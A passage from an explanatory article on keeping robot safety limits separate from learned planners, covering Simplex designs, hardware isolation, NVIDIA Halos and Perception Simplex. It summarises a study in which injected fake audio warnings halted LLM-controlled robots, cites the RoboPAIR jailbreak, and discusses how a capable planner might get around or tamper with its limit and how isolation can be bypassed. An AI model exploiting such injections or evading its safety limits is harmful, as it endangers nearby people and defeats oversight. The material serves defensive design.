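The comparison with a reference monitor has limits. Anderson assumed working or fault-tolerant hardware and left physical security to other measures. Safety engineers can't assume the hardware works, so they calculate failure rates. A reference monitor also receives each request exactly as the program makes it, but a safety module has to measure its surroundings and can miss a person even if it meets all three requirements.

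### Evidence that survives retraining

A second argument for separation would hold even if no planner ever changed a limit. Developers retrain planners often, and each new version may behave differently around people. If the vehicle's safety depends on the planner's behaviour, test results from the old version may not apply to the new one.

*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls a safeguard policy-independent if it can act without relying on the learned policy. Examples include safety-rated stops, mechanical interlocks and independently enforced speed limits. The paper proposes listing a robot's critical hazards and calculating the share that have at least one such safeguard. For the remaining hazards, a new policy can invalidate part of the safety evidence. Hazards with a policy-independent safeguard need fresh checks mainly when the safeguard,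 its sensing, its timing or the operating conditions change.

Separate safeguards can greatly reduce the testing needed after each retraining. The formula that gave a possible failure rate of 22% after twelve successful trials at Siemens also shows that it takes about 3,000 trials without a failure to rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000. Suppose a vehicle has ten critical hazards, seven of them with a policy-independent safeguard, and its developers retrain the planner every week. They would need about 9,000 trials a week for the other three hazards, compared with 30,000 if none of the ten had a separate safeguard.

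This works only if the evidence never depended on how the old planner drove. The example vehicle's 0.95 m field is too short under hard acceleration. If engineers approved it because the planner at the time accelerated gently, retraining the planner could invalidate the approval even if the module stayed the same. They can avoid this by calculating the field for the hardest acceleration the motors can produce, or by having the module limit acceleration as well. Yang and colleagues also caution that their measure only counts safeguards. It doesn't measure how much risk remains, and a safeguard is only as dependable as its sensing, timing and signal path integrity.

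### Safety rules in the model's instructions

A simpler alternative, which needs no separate module, is to write the limit into the instructions of the language model that controls the robot, for example "stay at least 2 m from people". The model can then interpret the rule sensibly. But the rule is only part of the model's input, and how the model responds to it depends on the rest of that input. There is also no stored limit to which premise 3 could apply.

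Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, tested how easily outsiders can exploit this. They simulated a home robot controlled by four different models and inserted short warnings, such as "thermal runaway detected in motor", into the transcript of its microphone audio. When the instructions told the model to trust audio, the five most effective phrases halted the robot in 68% of trials on average. Varying the phrases made the attack more effective. Gemini 3 Flash halted in 98% of trials when it received three different phrases in a row, apparently because it took them as independent evidence of an emergency.

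A robot that halts for no reason is a nuisance, but it hasn't loosened a limit. The danger comes from trying to prevent such halts. When Steinberg and Gal told the models to treat all audio as unreliable, halts fell to 12% on average, but every model responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. One model, Qwen3-VL, rarely halted but was still disrupted in 98% of trials, mostly because it kept acknowledging the warnings instead of working. None of the seven sets of instructions they tried enabled the models to reliably distinguish false alarms from real ones.

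Better safety training may not solve this. Steinberg and Gal also tested a version of Qwen3-VL without its safety training, and it halted in 14.5% of trials, about as often as the original (13.8%). Newer models might do better than these four, but a false warning and a real one can use exactly the same words. To tell them apart, a model would need other information, such as the motor's temperature.

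The attack can also work in the dangerous direction. Steinberg and Gal cite RoboPAIR, an earlier attack that gets language models to produce harmful plans for robots. The example vehicle's scanner takes no instructions in words, so no phrase can shrink its field. Anyone can still stop the vehicle by putting a box in front of it, but making it ignore the box is much harder. Steinberg and Gal recommend defences outside the language model, including hardware interlocks, but did not test any.

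### Does a well-trained planner need an outside limit?

The strongest objection is that separation solves the wrong problem. A good planner can predict that someone is about to step out from behind a rack and steer around them. A fixed limit of 2.0 m can only slow or stop the vehicle, and it does so even when the planner would have passed safely at 1.5 m. If developers can train a planner to give proper weight to people's safety, the outside limit wastes up to 4 minutes an hour and adds nothing. If they can't, a sufficiently capable planner may get around the limit anyway.

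Everitt and colleagues (2016) argue that it would be hard to keep highly intelligent agents from finding ways to modify themselves, so making them not want to is the more robust solution. In the post *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, DeepMind's safety researchers likewise do not expect isolating or encrypting a reward function to work indefinitely as agents become more capable.

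The main reply is that nobody can yet show that a planner is good enough. Yang and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a warehouse robot that takes 2 unsafe actions in 1,000 trials with people present. Statistically, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. At that rate, a robot that met 20 people an hour would take an unsafe action about once every eight hours. The MiR250's personnel detection is rated at one dangerous failure in about 155 years of running. The two figures don't measure the same thing, since many unsafe actions hurt nobody and the rating leaves out people the scanner fails to detect. Still, the difference is so large that replacing the module with a planner would require far more evidence.

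As the planner improves, the device also loses less time to the module's stops. A planner that anticipates people and gives them room triggers fewer stops, which brings the loss below 4 minutes an hour. If the planner turns out to be worse than its developers believed, the module can still stop the device to protect people. This benefit is smaller if both systems tend to miss the same people.

The point about capability is harder to answer. It matters little for a planner that can only set wheel speeds, but much more for a humanoid that can use tools, log in to computers and persuade staff. Developers of such a robot would also need to work on the planner's incentives, because they cannot be confident that they have found every way the robot could change the limit.

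The view that learned planners need outside supervision has support in both research and industry. Michael Bearman's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (EHS Today, 2026) takes the position in its title. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) argues that end-to-end learned policies are insufficient where tasks and surroundings are open-ended, and calls for separate layers that monitor the robot and intervene. But these layers would also check whether an action makes sense in context and fits what people intend, which a fixed stopping distance can't do. A vehicle that always stops 2.0 m from people can still park in front of a fire exit, and preventing that takes either a good planner or a supervisor far more complex than a scanner with a stored field.

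## How is the module separated in software and in hardware?

A device needs a planner good enough to do the job and a module simple enough to verify. Engineers usually combine the two with the Simplex architecture, a design from the 1990s in which simple software supervises complex software and can take control from it. How well this protects a safety limit depends on how much the planner and the module still share.

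### The Simplex architecture

In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) set out to make software upgrades safer. Factories kept outdated control software because a faulty replacement could halt production. In one of their examples, a plant never adopted a proven process improvement because the last change to the control program had stopped everything and the technician who wrote the program had left.

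Simplex lets a factory run new software without relying on it to be correct. A complex controller, which may contain errors, normally runs the machine. A safety controller performs less well but is simple enough to verify. A decision module monitors the machine and switches to the safety controller before the machine reaches a state that the safety controller could not recover it from.

On the example vehicle, the planner is the complex controller, and the safety controller only has to brake. The decision module checks whether the nearest obstacle is within the protective distance for the current speed. The vehicle brakes when the obstacle is 2.0 m away at a speed of 2 m/s, or 0.95 m away at 1 m/s.

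A machine that has to keep its balance needs a subtler rule. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, applied Simplex to a pendulum that a motor holds upright. Every 2 ms, their monitor calculates an instability index:

*I* = **x**ᵀ*P* **x**

The vector **x** contains two angles and two rotation speeds, and the matrix *P* sets how much each counts. The index *I* behaves like a squared distance from upright, and the safety controller can recover the pendulum from any state where *I* is below 1. If only one angle mattered and the safety controller could recover from any lean below 20°, the index would be (angle/20°)², so a lean of 10° would give 0.25. When *I* reaches 1, the monitor switches from a neural network to the safety controller. It switches back only when *I* falls below 0.1, so that the controllers don't keep alternating.

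Between two checks, a bad command could push the pendulum past the boundary. The monitor would have to predict the next state to strictly guarantee that this cannot happen. Nesti and colleagues left out this prediction because their boundary was cautious and the problem never arose in their experiments. Similarly, the reaction time used to calculate a vehicle's protective distance has to include the interval between two checks for obstacles.

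Sha and colleagues demonstrated Simplex by inviting audiences to insert bugs into a pendulum's control software while it was running. They report that the changes could improve the control but not degrade it. However, *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that this guarantee holds only if the safety controller and decision module run correctly in every control cycle. The original design protects against errors in the complex controller, but not against a crash of the computer that all three parts share.

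### Why advice to the planner is not enough

If a module's only output is a message to the planner, it may protect nobody, even if it detects people perfectly and the planner cannot change its stored limit. The planner still decides whether and when to brake. If it responds 0.5 s late, the effect is the same as cutting a stored limit of 2.0 m to 1.0 m, and a planner that has learned that most warnings come to nothing might not brake at all.

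Sha and colleagues avoid this by allowing the complex software to exchange messages only within its own subsystem. The safety unit handles all communication with the outside, which may include the signals to and from the machine. They say this arrangement is necessary for the safety unit to be able to hold the complex software in a safe state.

Advice is still useful alongside an override, because a planner that receives warning of a stop can slow the device early or take another aisle. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier variant, Neural Simplex, in which the safety side sends the complex controller limited information to reduce unnecessary takeovers.

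### How the isolation works

The override should come after the planner and as close to the motors as possible, because any software between the override and the motors could change its command. On the MiR250, the override acts on the switches that power the motors. A weaker version is a program that receives the planner's speed commands and either forwards them or replaces them with zero. This works only if the planner has no other way to send commands to the motors.

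Memory protection keeps the planner from overwriting the stored limit. A circuit in the processor holds a list of the memory locations that each program may use. If the planner tries to write to the location that holds the 2.0 m limit, the circuit blocks the write and reports an error. Graphics processors, which run many learned planners, can write to memory without going through the main processor, so the chip needs a similar check for them. NVIDIA lists such checks among the features of IGX Thor, its computer for robots.

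The planner could hold up the module by using too much processor time. To prevent this, Sha and colleagues suggest either counting the processor cycles that the complex software uses or giving the safety software higher priority. Priority alone may not be enough on a modern chip, because programs on different processor cores still compete for the same memory. The system Nesti and colleagues used therefore also reserves memory bandwidth and part of the cache, the chip's fast temporary memory, for each side.

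One-way data links let the planner request a speed but prevent it from changing the module's measurements or limits. The module may write its measurements to an area of memory that the planner can only read. The planner may write its speed commands to another area, which the module can only read.

The settings can be read-only or digitally signed. To sign a settings file, the manufacturer uses a secret key to calculate a code from it, and the module checks the code before accepting the file. If someone changes a setting from 2.0 m to 1.0 m, the code no longer matches. The code still matches if a genuine file is out of date or belongs to a lighter vehicle, so the module can detect these errors only if the file also includes a version and vehicle number for it to check.

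Software with read-only access to data can sometimes still change it. In an example from NVIDIA's *Deployment Guide* for a camera-based safety system, the safety software runs in a container, which isolates it from other programs. The command that gives the container read-only access to the list of cameras also gives it access to the service that manages containers on the host computer, which usually amounts to administrator rights. Malicious software inside the container could use these rights to change the list.

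A heartbeat is a short message that one part sends to another at regular intervals. If the heartbeat stops, the receiver treats this as a fault and stops the device, so cutting the link cannot disable the override. A watchdog timer applies the same idea inside a computer. The software must reset a countdown regularly, or the hardware intervenes. NC State University's *Dependable Systems* (2025) lists watchdog timers and memory protection among the usual safety monitors.

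The heartbeat interval has to be short, because a delay of 0.2 s uses up the example vehicle's whole margin. If the module sends a heartbeat every 50 ms and the motor controller stops the vehicle after three missed heartbeats, a broken link delays the stop by up to 0.15 s, or 0.3 m. Adding that 0.3 m to the protective field would be safer than taking it from the margin. A heartbeat shows only that a program is running, so a module with a dirty scanner could keep sending one.

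### Degrees of separation

The table lists six arrangements. Each row assumes that the device also has the protections in the rows above it.

| What the module has to itself | What the planner can no longer reach | What they still share | Routes to a lower limit it closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | The module's working memory | Operating system, processor, disk, sensors, power | Accidental overwriting |
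| Partition under a hypervisor | The module's operating system, files and ports | Chip, hypervisor, power | Rewriting by a planner with administrator rights; most delays from a busy processor |
| Safety processor on the same chip | The module's processor cores and clock | Chip, circuit board, cooling | Blocking the module by crashing the main processor |
| Computer | The module's hardware | Sensors, battery, networks | Flaws in a shared chip or hypervisor |
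| Sensors and power | The module's measurements and power supply | The device's body and position | False reports from the planner's sensors; voltage dips |
| Cameras in the building | The module's viewpoint | The building and its network | Hiding a person behind a rack |

A separate computer does not always isolate the module better than a shared one. MiR's safety controller ran on its own computer, yet software that used the controller's default password had more control over the limits than a planner confined to its own process on a shared computer would have. A separate computer therefore needs access rules as much as a shared one does.

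None of the six arrangements prevents the planner from driving with an excessive load or an authorised person from installing the wrong limit. Preventing a wrong limit from being installed depends on the procedures for approving changes.

### A separate process: Safe-ROS

In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built a safety system for a four-wheeled robot that inspects nuclear waste stores. The robot uses ROS, a common framework in which programs exchange messages over named channels. The safety program runs in a different programming environment from the navigation software and has one rule, which is to stop the robot if the laser scanner detects an obstacle within 5 cm. An interceptor program between the navigation software and the motors normally forwards speed commands but replaces them with zero after a stop message.

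Benjumea and colleagues used a model checker, a tool that explores every possible behaviour of a program. With it, they confirmed that whenever the safety program records an obstacle as too close, it eventually records the robot as stopped. They also proved that a model of the interceptor outputs zero whenever it has received a stop request.

In simulation, the robot visited three inspection points in a waste store. It triggered so many safety stops that the team had to adjust the navigation software to keep the robot away from obstacles. In the laboratory, the team moved obstacles into the robot's path, and it stopped every time, though they do not give the number of trials.

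"Eventually" sets no time limit, but a robot 5 cm from an obstacle must stop quickly. With a reaction time of 0.1 s and a deceleration of 2 m/s², it could stop within 5 cm only from speeds below about 0.3 m/s. At higher speeds it would hit the obstacle even if the program behaved exactly as proved.

The separation is also limited. The safety program and the navigation software shared a computer, a laser scanner and some ROS packages, and Benjumea and colleagues say a final version should use separate hardware and sensors. In their model of the interceptor, a message on the stop channel can either request a stop or cancel one. The version of ROS they used does not normally restrict which programs may send messages on a channel, so a planner that could start its own programs might cancel a stop or send commands directly to the motors. The proof does not rule this out, because it covers how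 the interceptor responds to messages, not which programs send them.

### A separate partition: the Simplex rover

A hypervisor is a small program that runs beneath the operating systems and divides one computer into several virtual machines. Each virtual machine has its own operating system and its own share of the memory, processor cores and ports. Even a planner with administrator rights in one virtual machine cannot open another's files unless the hypervisor is flawed or misconfigured.

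Nesti and colleagues used this arrangement on an AgileX Scout Mini rover, the same model as in Safe-ROS. One virtual machine connects to the camera and the internet and runs the neural network that steers the rover. The safe virtual machine has no internet connection, and only it can access the laser scanner and the motors. It sends measured distances to the neural network through a one-way buffer and receives speed commands through another. The neural network therefore cannot alter the module's measurements, and every motor command has to pass through the module.

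The module limits the rover's speed according to the distance to the nearest obstacle:

- In the outer zone, it reduces any higher speed command to 1.5 m/s.
- In the middle zone, it reduces any higher speed command to 1 m/s.
- In the inner zone, it stops the rover, and a person has to acknowledge the stop before the neural network can drive again.

Beyond these zones, the rover follows the neural network's commands unchanged. To test the forward zones, Nesti and colleagues drove the rover toward a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 m/s, and it stopped without a collision. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the module triggered a stop within one scanner cycle of 100 ms. They made the side zones smaller because the corridor was only about 2 m wide and larger zones would have caused many false stops. They considered this safe because the neural network normally commands at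 most 1 m/s. Relying on that limit partly undermines the separation, since a different planner might approach a side wall faster.

Nesti and colleagues also simulated an attacker who doubled the neural network's speed commands to as much as 2 m/s. The rover swerved more and entered the outer and middle zones, where the module cut its speed. It completed the 20 m course without a safety stop. The test shows that the module can limit a dangerous command, but it gives little evidence about whether an attacker could break out of one virtual machine into the other. Nesti and colleagues say the simulation may not count as a proper cyberattack.

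The isolation added almost no delay. More than 99% of 10,000 test messages made the round trip between the virtual machines within 10 microseconds, the time a rover at 3 m/s takes to move 0.03 mm. Dividing the ports and processor cores between the two sides took more effort. The safe side also ran Linux and ROS, which contain far too much code to verify completely, so that side does not meet Anderson's requirement that a checker be small. For the pendulum, the same team ran the safe side on a small real-time operating system instead.

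### Separate processors and computers

A hypervisor cannot protect the safety module if the chip they both run on fails. Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009), in *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety*, moved the safety controller and decision module to dedicated hardware because, they argue, even a formally verified safety program remains vulnerable to errors in the operating system, the supporting software and the processor. They tested the design on a pendulum system, where it withstood faults deliberately introduced into the controller software and operating system. They also applied it to a pacemaker.

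Protection against attackers is another reason to separate the module. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, reprogrammed industrial controllers so that motors ran outside their safe range while operators saw normal readings. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) describes a system designed to keep a machine safe even if an attacker has full administrator rights on the main computer. Its safety controller runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for a particular task. The FPGA reads the sensors and drives the motor, and the main computer can only send it commands. Mohan and colleagues suggest that a final version could use an FPGA that nobody can rewrite, which would also protect the stored limits.

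The FPGA also times the control program. The program's normal running time varied by only about 0.6 microseconds, so inserted code would show up as a delay. This check would work poorly for a learned planner, because running time on a graphics processor varies much more. The main protection would still work, because it depends on the machine's state and not on how the planner computes its commands.

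Separate hardware adds cost and takes up space. *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (2018) proposes a cheaper design with a single processor, which restarts the whole system after a fault. The restart clears the fault, but the machine has to stay safe until the system is running again, which would be much easier for a parked vehicle than for a humanoid in mid-step.

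Putting the safety processor on the same chip as the planner is a compromise. Texas Instruments (2022), which sells chips for this purpose, describes the traditional design as two external safety controllers, each with its own data, clock and power paths. It says manufacturers are moving these functions onto the main chip to save space and cost, with separate power and clocks for different cores. NVIDIA's IGX Thor has such a "safety island", with its own processors, memory, power supply and clocks. NVIDIA's safety brief also describes a separate microcontroller on the circuit board that monitors the chip for faults. The microcontroller is important because overheating or physical damage could disable the planner and the safety island together, a common cause failure.

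### Separate sensors and power

A separate computer still receives false data if it relies on a faulty sensor. On the rover, the planner cannot alter the scanner's data, but a blinded scanner would give false data to both the planner and the safety module. A second scanner of the same model would protect against a broken part but not against a shared weakness, such as failing to detect dark trousers. Similarly, copies of a program provide no defence against errors in its design, as Sha and colleagues pointed out in 1995. *Synergistic Simplex* recommends different algorithms or types of sensor for this reason, particularly for learned components.

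Whether the module needs its own power supply depends on the device. The example vehicle stops safely without power, but a humanoid or a car on a motorway does not. Low voltage can be more dangerous than none, because a processor may make errors before it shuts down. A planner could cause a voltage dip by accelerating hard on a weak battery, even without access to the module. A separate supply or a low-voltage detector that triggers a stop would protect against this.

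### Cameras in the building: NVIDIA Halos

Even with its own sensors, a module on a vehicle sees only what is visible from the vehicle. A ceiling camera can see behind a rack, and its view does not depend on the route the planner chooses. NVIDIA's Outside-In Safety Blueprint, an open-source template for systems that use such external cameras, is part of Halos for Robotics, launched in June 2026. In the blueprint, learned software detects and tracks people and vehicles in the camera images. Other software combines the results and discards old ones, and a decision maker then sends the vehicle a command to stop, change speed or mute its onboard safety system.

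The main example is an autonomous forklift that loads trailers. Its scanners can mistake the trailer walls and cargo for obstacles, so it crawls or stops. According to NVIDIA's *Integration Guide*, the decision maker mutes the forklift's safety function if the forklift is in the trailer and nobody is in the trailer or in a restricted area near the entrance. If any of these conditions fails, the safety function comes back on.

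In this example, the cameras replace the onboard protection inside the trailer. The system counts people as they cross a virtual line at the entrance. If it misses someone going in, the count stays at zero, and the forklift could drive toward that person with its safety function muted. NVIDIA adds a monitor that detects blocked cameras and unusual images, such as those from a dimly lit warehouse. The monitor can catch conditions that make errors likely, but the system may still miss a person in a clear image.

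Some faults make the decision maker switch the forklift's safety function back on and keep it on until it receives an external release request, which it rejects while the fault persists. Detecting a lost connection to the forklift takes longer. By default, NVIDIA's sample program for the receiving end raises a fault only after ten missed heartbeats, which takes about 55 s. If the forklift kept following its last command during that time, a person could walk into the trailer while the safety function was still muted, so a forklift manufacturer would need a far shorter limit. The launch command in the *Deployment Guide* raises the number to 100, or about nine minutes, although NVIDIA advises using this only for demonstrations.

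The degree of separation also depends on how a customer installs the system. The decision maker can run on an ordinary server, on IGX Thor's main processor or on its safety island. Even when it runs on the safety island, the software that sends it events runs on the main processor. The decision maker checks each message for errors with a checksum, a short code calculated from the content. Unlike a signature, a checksum needs no secret key, so an attacker who controlled the main processor could forge a message reporting that the trailer was empty.

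### What inspectors have certified

NVIDIA's design documents describe more than outside inspectors have certified. NVIDIA says Halos Core, the operating system layer, is certified to automotive safety standards, but robot developers can so far get it only as early-access software. NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* page says the German testing company TÜV Rheinland has inspected the forklift application as a "safety concept", which is not the same as certifying a product. NVIDIA's announcement gives no detection rates or accident figures for the application.

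NVIDIA calls the chip's hardware development process "compliant" with the car standard ISO 26262 but only "compatible" with IEC 61508, the general standard for safety electronics. For random hardware failures, it calls the chip compatible with safety integrity level (SIL) 2 and the safety island with level 3. For a safety function that runs continuously, IEC 61508 allows between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour at level 2, and a tenth of that at level 3. The MiR250's personnel detection, at 7.36 × 10⁻⁷, would fall within level 2. These levels don't measure how often a learned model overlooks a person while the hardware works perfectly.

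Every finished robot still needs its own certificate. NVIDIA runs an accredited inspection laboratory that checks whether a manufacturer has integrated the Halos components correctly, and the manufacturer then takes the results to an independent certification body. *Nvidia introduces Halos for Robotics to bridge the physical AI safety gap* (Dotson, 2026) identifies Agility Robotics as the first company to adopt Halos for Robotics. Agility is using the laboratory to prepare its humanoid robot Digit for certification.

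## Why does the module need its own perception?

If the module relies on a learned model to detect people, protecting the stored limit may achieve nothing. Suppose nothing can change the example vehicle's 2.0 m limit, but the module gets its list of nearby objects from the same neural network the planner uses. When the network misses a person in the aisle, the module has no distance to compare with 2.0 m. The override never begins, and the vehicle hits the person at 2 m/s. In the formula *E* = min(*L*, *s*), the detection distance *s* is zero, so the limit in effect *E* is also zero, however large the stored limit *L* is.

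*TRIM* (2026), which studies networks that find objects in laser scanner data, calls this kind of failure silent. The planner receives no sign that anything is missing, and the network may be working well on everything else. The paper's examples are a pedestrian emerging from behind a parked vehicle and a cyclist near the edge of the sensor's view. More generally, *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) states that a proof that a controller is safe with perfect measurements no longer guarantees safety once a neural network supplies the measurements.

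One response is to monitor the network's internal activity. *TRIM* summarises this activity over several frames to estimate whether the network has missed an object. This worked better than a matched monitor that used single frames, but the paper presents it as a lightweight warning signal, not as a safety mechanism in its own right. Such a monitor still depends on the missed person affecting the network's internal activity in some way.

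Another response is to give the module its own perception, using a method simple enough to analyse. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2024) does this for driverless cars. The planner keeps its neural networks, while the module runs a geometric method alongside them. If the module finds an obstacle that the networks have missed and the car might hit, it applies the brakes.

### Asking only whether something is there

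Bansal and colleagues concentrate on missed obstacles because these recur in fatal crashes. They reviewed four crashes that US investigators had reported on. The car's system failed to detect a truck in one, a white semi-trailer in another, and a crash attenuator, a cushion that protects cars from the end of a barrier, in a third. In the fourth, the 2018 Uber crash, the system kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ignored the person as a result. Bansal and colleagues caution that these failures did not necessarily cause the crashes.

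Their module does not classify objects at all. Let *X* be the set of all positions on the road, and let *O*₁ to *O*ₘ be the areas that the obstacles occupy. To avoid a collision, the car has to stay outside every one of these areas, which is the same as staying outside all of them combined:

(*X* ∖ *O*₁) ∩ … ∩ (*X* ∖ *O*ₘ) = *X* ∖ (*O*₁ ∪ … ∪ *O*ₘ)

The right-hand side contains only the total occupied area. Given this area, a module can avoid collisions without separating one obstacle from the next or identifying which of them is a person. The planner can still use labels, for example to predict that a pedestrian will cross.

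The module also does not need to measure an obstacle's exact height, as long as it can determine whether the car can pass underneath. It does not need to detect anything completely hidden behind another obstacle, because the car would hit the one in front first. This holds only while the object stays hidden, so it does not cover a person who steps out from behind a parked car.

The module still has to know how far away the obstacle is and which line on the road the car cannot cross without hitting it. If the module underestimates the distance, the car brakes too early, which is a nuisance but does not cause a collision. Bansal and colleagues therefore limit only overestimates, which make the car brake too late. In their tests, the limit is 10 cm plus 5% of the distance, or 3.1 m at 60 m.

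### Separating obstacles from the ground

The MiR250's scanner sends its beam parallel to the floor, so anything it hits is an obstacle. A driverless car often has a roof-mounted lidar, a laser scanner with many beams at different angles. Most of the downward beams hit the road, so the module has to work out which measured points belong to the road. On the Waymo cars that Bansal and colleagues used as an example, the lidar is about 2.2 m above the ground and has 64 lasers, pointing from 17.6° below the horizontal to 2.4° above it.

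For this it uses Depth Clustering, an existing method with no learned components. The method takes the points in one vertical column, starting with the lowest, which it assumes is on the road. It then calculates the slope between each point and the one below it:

*α* = arctan(Δ*z* / Δ*x*)

Here Δ*z* is the difference in height between the two points and Δ*x* is the difference in their horizontal distance from the car. The slope is 0° on a level road and 90° on a vertical surface. If the slope changes by more than 10° from one pair of points to the next, the method treats the upper point and every point above it in that column as part of an obstacle.

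Suppose a lidar is 2 m above the ground, its beams are 1° apart, and one of them reaches the road 19 m away. At each of the distances below, exactly one beam hits a box 0.4 m high standing ahead of the lidar.

| Distance to the box | Last point on the road | Height at which the beam hits the box | Slope | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 19.0 m | 0.25 m | 14° | Obstacle |
| 21 m | 19.0 m | 0.16 m | 5° | Mistaken for road |
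| 23 m | 22.8 m | 0.39 m | 65° | Obstacle |

The method misses the box at 21 m but detects it at 23 m, because a different beam hits the box there. Whether the method detects a low obstacle therefore depends on where the beams fall.

A taller obstacle removes this uncertainty. If two beams hit its vertical side, the slope between those points is 90°. The slope then rises from 0° on the road to 90° in two steps, so at least one step must be 45° or more. That is well above the 10° threshold, so the method cannot classify the obstacle as road.

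### The detectability bound

The lowest height at which detection is certain goes up and down with distance, as the box example suggests, but it tends to rise because the beams spread out. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, drew a straight line that never falls below this jagged curve. If an obstacle of height *h* at distance *x* satisfies the following condition, the method is guaranteed to separate it from the road:

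*h* ≥ *k* × *x* + *b*

The constants *k* and *b* depend on the lidar's height, its beam angles and the 10° threshold. The analysis also covers obstacles with sloping sides, car bodies that begin above the ground, sloping roads and small measurement errors. For the Waymo lidar, the jagged curves stayed below 0.5 m at all distances up to 75 m.

No comparable bound existed for a neural network. Its failures are also harder to describe, since a particular shape or pattern can make it miss an object that is obvious to a person. The geometric method's failures can be described physically, such as missing an obstacle that is too low or too thin. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* suggests that combining the two methods would make it harder to design an object that defeats both.

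The bound also gives the distance at which detection becomes certain. Suppose, with invented values, that *k* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.11 m. An obstacle 0.75 m high, about the height of a car's rear end in the simulations, then satisfies the condition within 64 m. A person lying on the road, perhaps 0.25 m high, does so only within 14 m. Someone therefore has to decide how low an obstacle the car must detect. Bansal and colleagues assume that a regulation sets this height.

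### When the module brakes

The module runs the following check whenever its own list of obstacles or the planner's list of objects changes:

1. It takes an obstacle from its own list and looks for an object in the planner's list that covers it.
2. If it finds one, it moves on to the next obstacle.
3. If not, it works out everywhere the obstacle could be during the time the car needs to stop, given the obstacle's position, speed and greatest possible acceleration.
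4. If this area overlaps with the car's planned path, the module brakes.

The comparison with the planner's list prevents many unnecessary stops. A car in traffic often has something ahead that it is going to steer around, and a module that braked for all of these objects would make driving very difficult.

The comparison also limits what the module can prevent. Bansal and colleagues describe a deer jumping in front of the car. If the planner's networks miss the deer, the module brakes. Once the networks detect it, the module releases the brakes, even if the car then hits the deer. The module cannot determine whether hitting the deer is better than swerving into another vehicle, so the planner makes that decision.

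Perception Simplex therefore protects people from a planner that fails to detect them, but not from one that detects them and makes a bad decision. If the planner listed every object and then drove into one, the module would not brake. The MiR250's scanner avoids this weakness because it stops the vehicle for anything in the protective field, whether or not the planner has detected it. Step 4 also relies on the path the planner reports, so the module could overlook a collision if the planner drove a different one.

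A Waymo recall shows why this distinction matters. In 2024, a driverless Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. ABC News' *Waymo recalls more than 600 self-driving vehicles for software, map updates* reports that nobody was hurt and that the recall covered the whole fleet of 672 vehicles. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049*, published by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, says such a collision could occur if the car's perception system gave a pole a "low damage score" and the map showed no hard road edge in front of it. This wording suggests that the system detected the pole but misjudged how much harm it could do. If so, the pole was probably on the planner's list, so Perception Simplex would not have braked, although a module that stopped for any solid object in the car's path would have.

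### The maximum safe speed

Braking helps only if the car is slow enough to stop within the distance at which detection is certain. The module therefore has a second override, which limits the car's speed at all times. It cannot wait for a fault before slowing the car, because a missed obstacle might lie just beyond that distance.

Let *D* be the distance available for stopping, which is the guaranteed detection distance minus a safety margin. Let *L* now stand for the latency, the time between the lidar measurement and the start of braking, and let *a* be the deceleration. At speed *v*, the car covers *v* × *L* before it brakes and *v*²/(2*a*) while braking. At the highest safe speed, these add up to exactly *D*:

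*D* = *v* × *L* + *v*² / (2*a*)

Multiplying by 2*a* and rearranging gives a quadratic equation:

*v*² + 2*aL* × *v* − 2*aD* = 0

Its positive solution is the maximum safe speed:

*v*ₘₐₓ = √((*aL*)² + 2*aD*) − *aL*

Suppose the module is certain to detect an obstacle from 64 m and engineers subtract a margin of 4 m, leaving a *D* of 60 m. With a deceleration of 6 m/s² and a latency of 0.2 s, *aL* is 1.2 m/s. The speed is then √(1.44 + 720) − 1.2, or about 25.7 m/s (92 km/h). At that speed, the car travels 5.1 m before it brakes and 54.9 m while braking.

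This is the protective distance formula solved for speed. In the warehouse, engineers start with a speed and calculate how far the module has to detect, whereas Bansal and colleagues start with how far the module is certain to detect and calculate the speed. The example vehicle in the warehouse has a protective distance of 2.0 m, of which 0.4 m is margin. Subtracting the margin gives *D* = 1.6 m, and with *a* = 2 m/s² and *L* = 0.3 s, the new formula gives exactly 2 m/s.

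| Situation | Distance *D* | Deceleration *a* | Latency *L* | Maximum safe speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 60 m | 6 m/s² | 0.2 s | 25.7 m/s |
| Slower computer | 60 m | 6 m/s² | 0.5 s | 24.0 m/s |
| Slippery road | 60 m | 3 m/s² | 0.2 s | 18.4 m/s |
| Person lying on the road | 13 m | 6 m/s² | 0.2 s | 11.3 m/s |

The last row uses the 14 m from the invented bound, minus a margin of 1 m. Detection distance matters far more than latency here. If the regulation required cars to detect a person lying on the road, the maximum speed would fall by more than half, to about 41 km/h. A lidar with more closely spaced beams would raise it again.

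### The test on Waymo recordings

Waymo publishes recordings from its cars, with labels marking each object's position and size. Bansal and colleagues tested their method on 16 clear-weather scenes, chosen at random from a set of 202 that Waymo provides for validation. The scenes included city streets, residential areas with pedestrians, and motorways. The team used only 16 because it had to check every possible miss by hand.

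| Stage | Number of obstacles |
|---|---|
| All labelled vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and unknown objects | 98,224 |
| Far enough away for the roof lidar | 93,030 |
| Posing a collision risk | 7,565 |
| Detected automatically | 7,402 |
| Possible misses | 163 |
| Misses left after manual review | 0 |

In 153 of the 163 cases, the team found that Waymo's label was larger than the object or in the wrong place, so a correct detection looked too far away or too small. The other ten were consecutive frames of a single vehicle. The method had split the vehicle into two parts, and the automatic check ignored one of them.

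These explanations are plausible, but the result depends on them. Without the manual review, the miss rate would be about 2.2%. The reviewers had also designed the system and knew which answer would support it.

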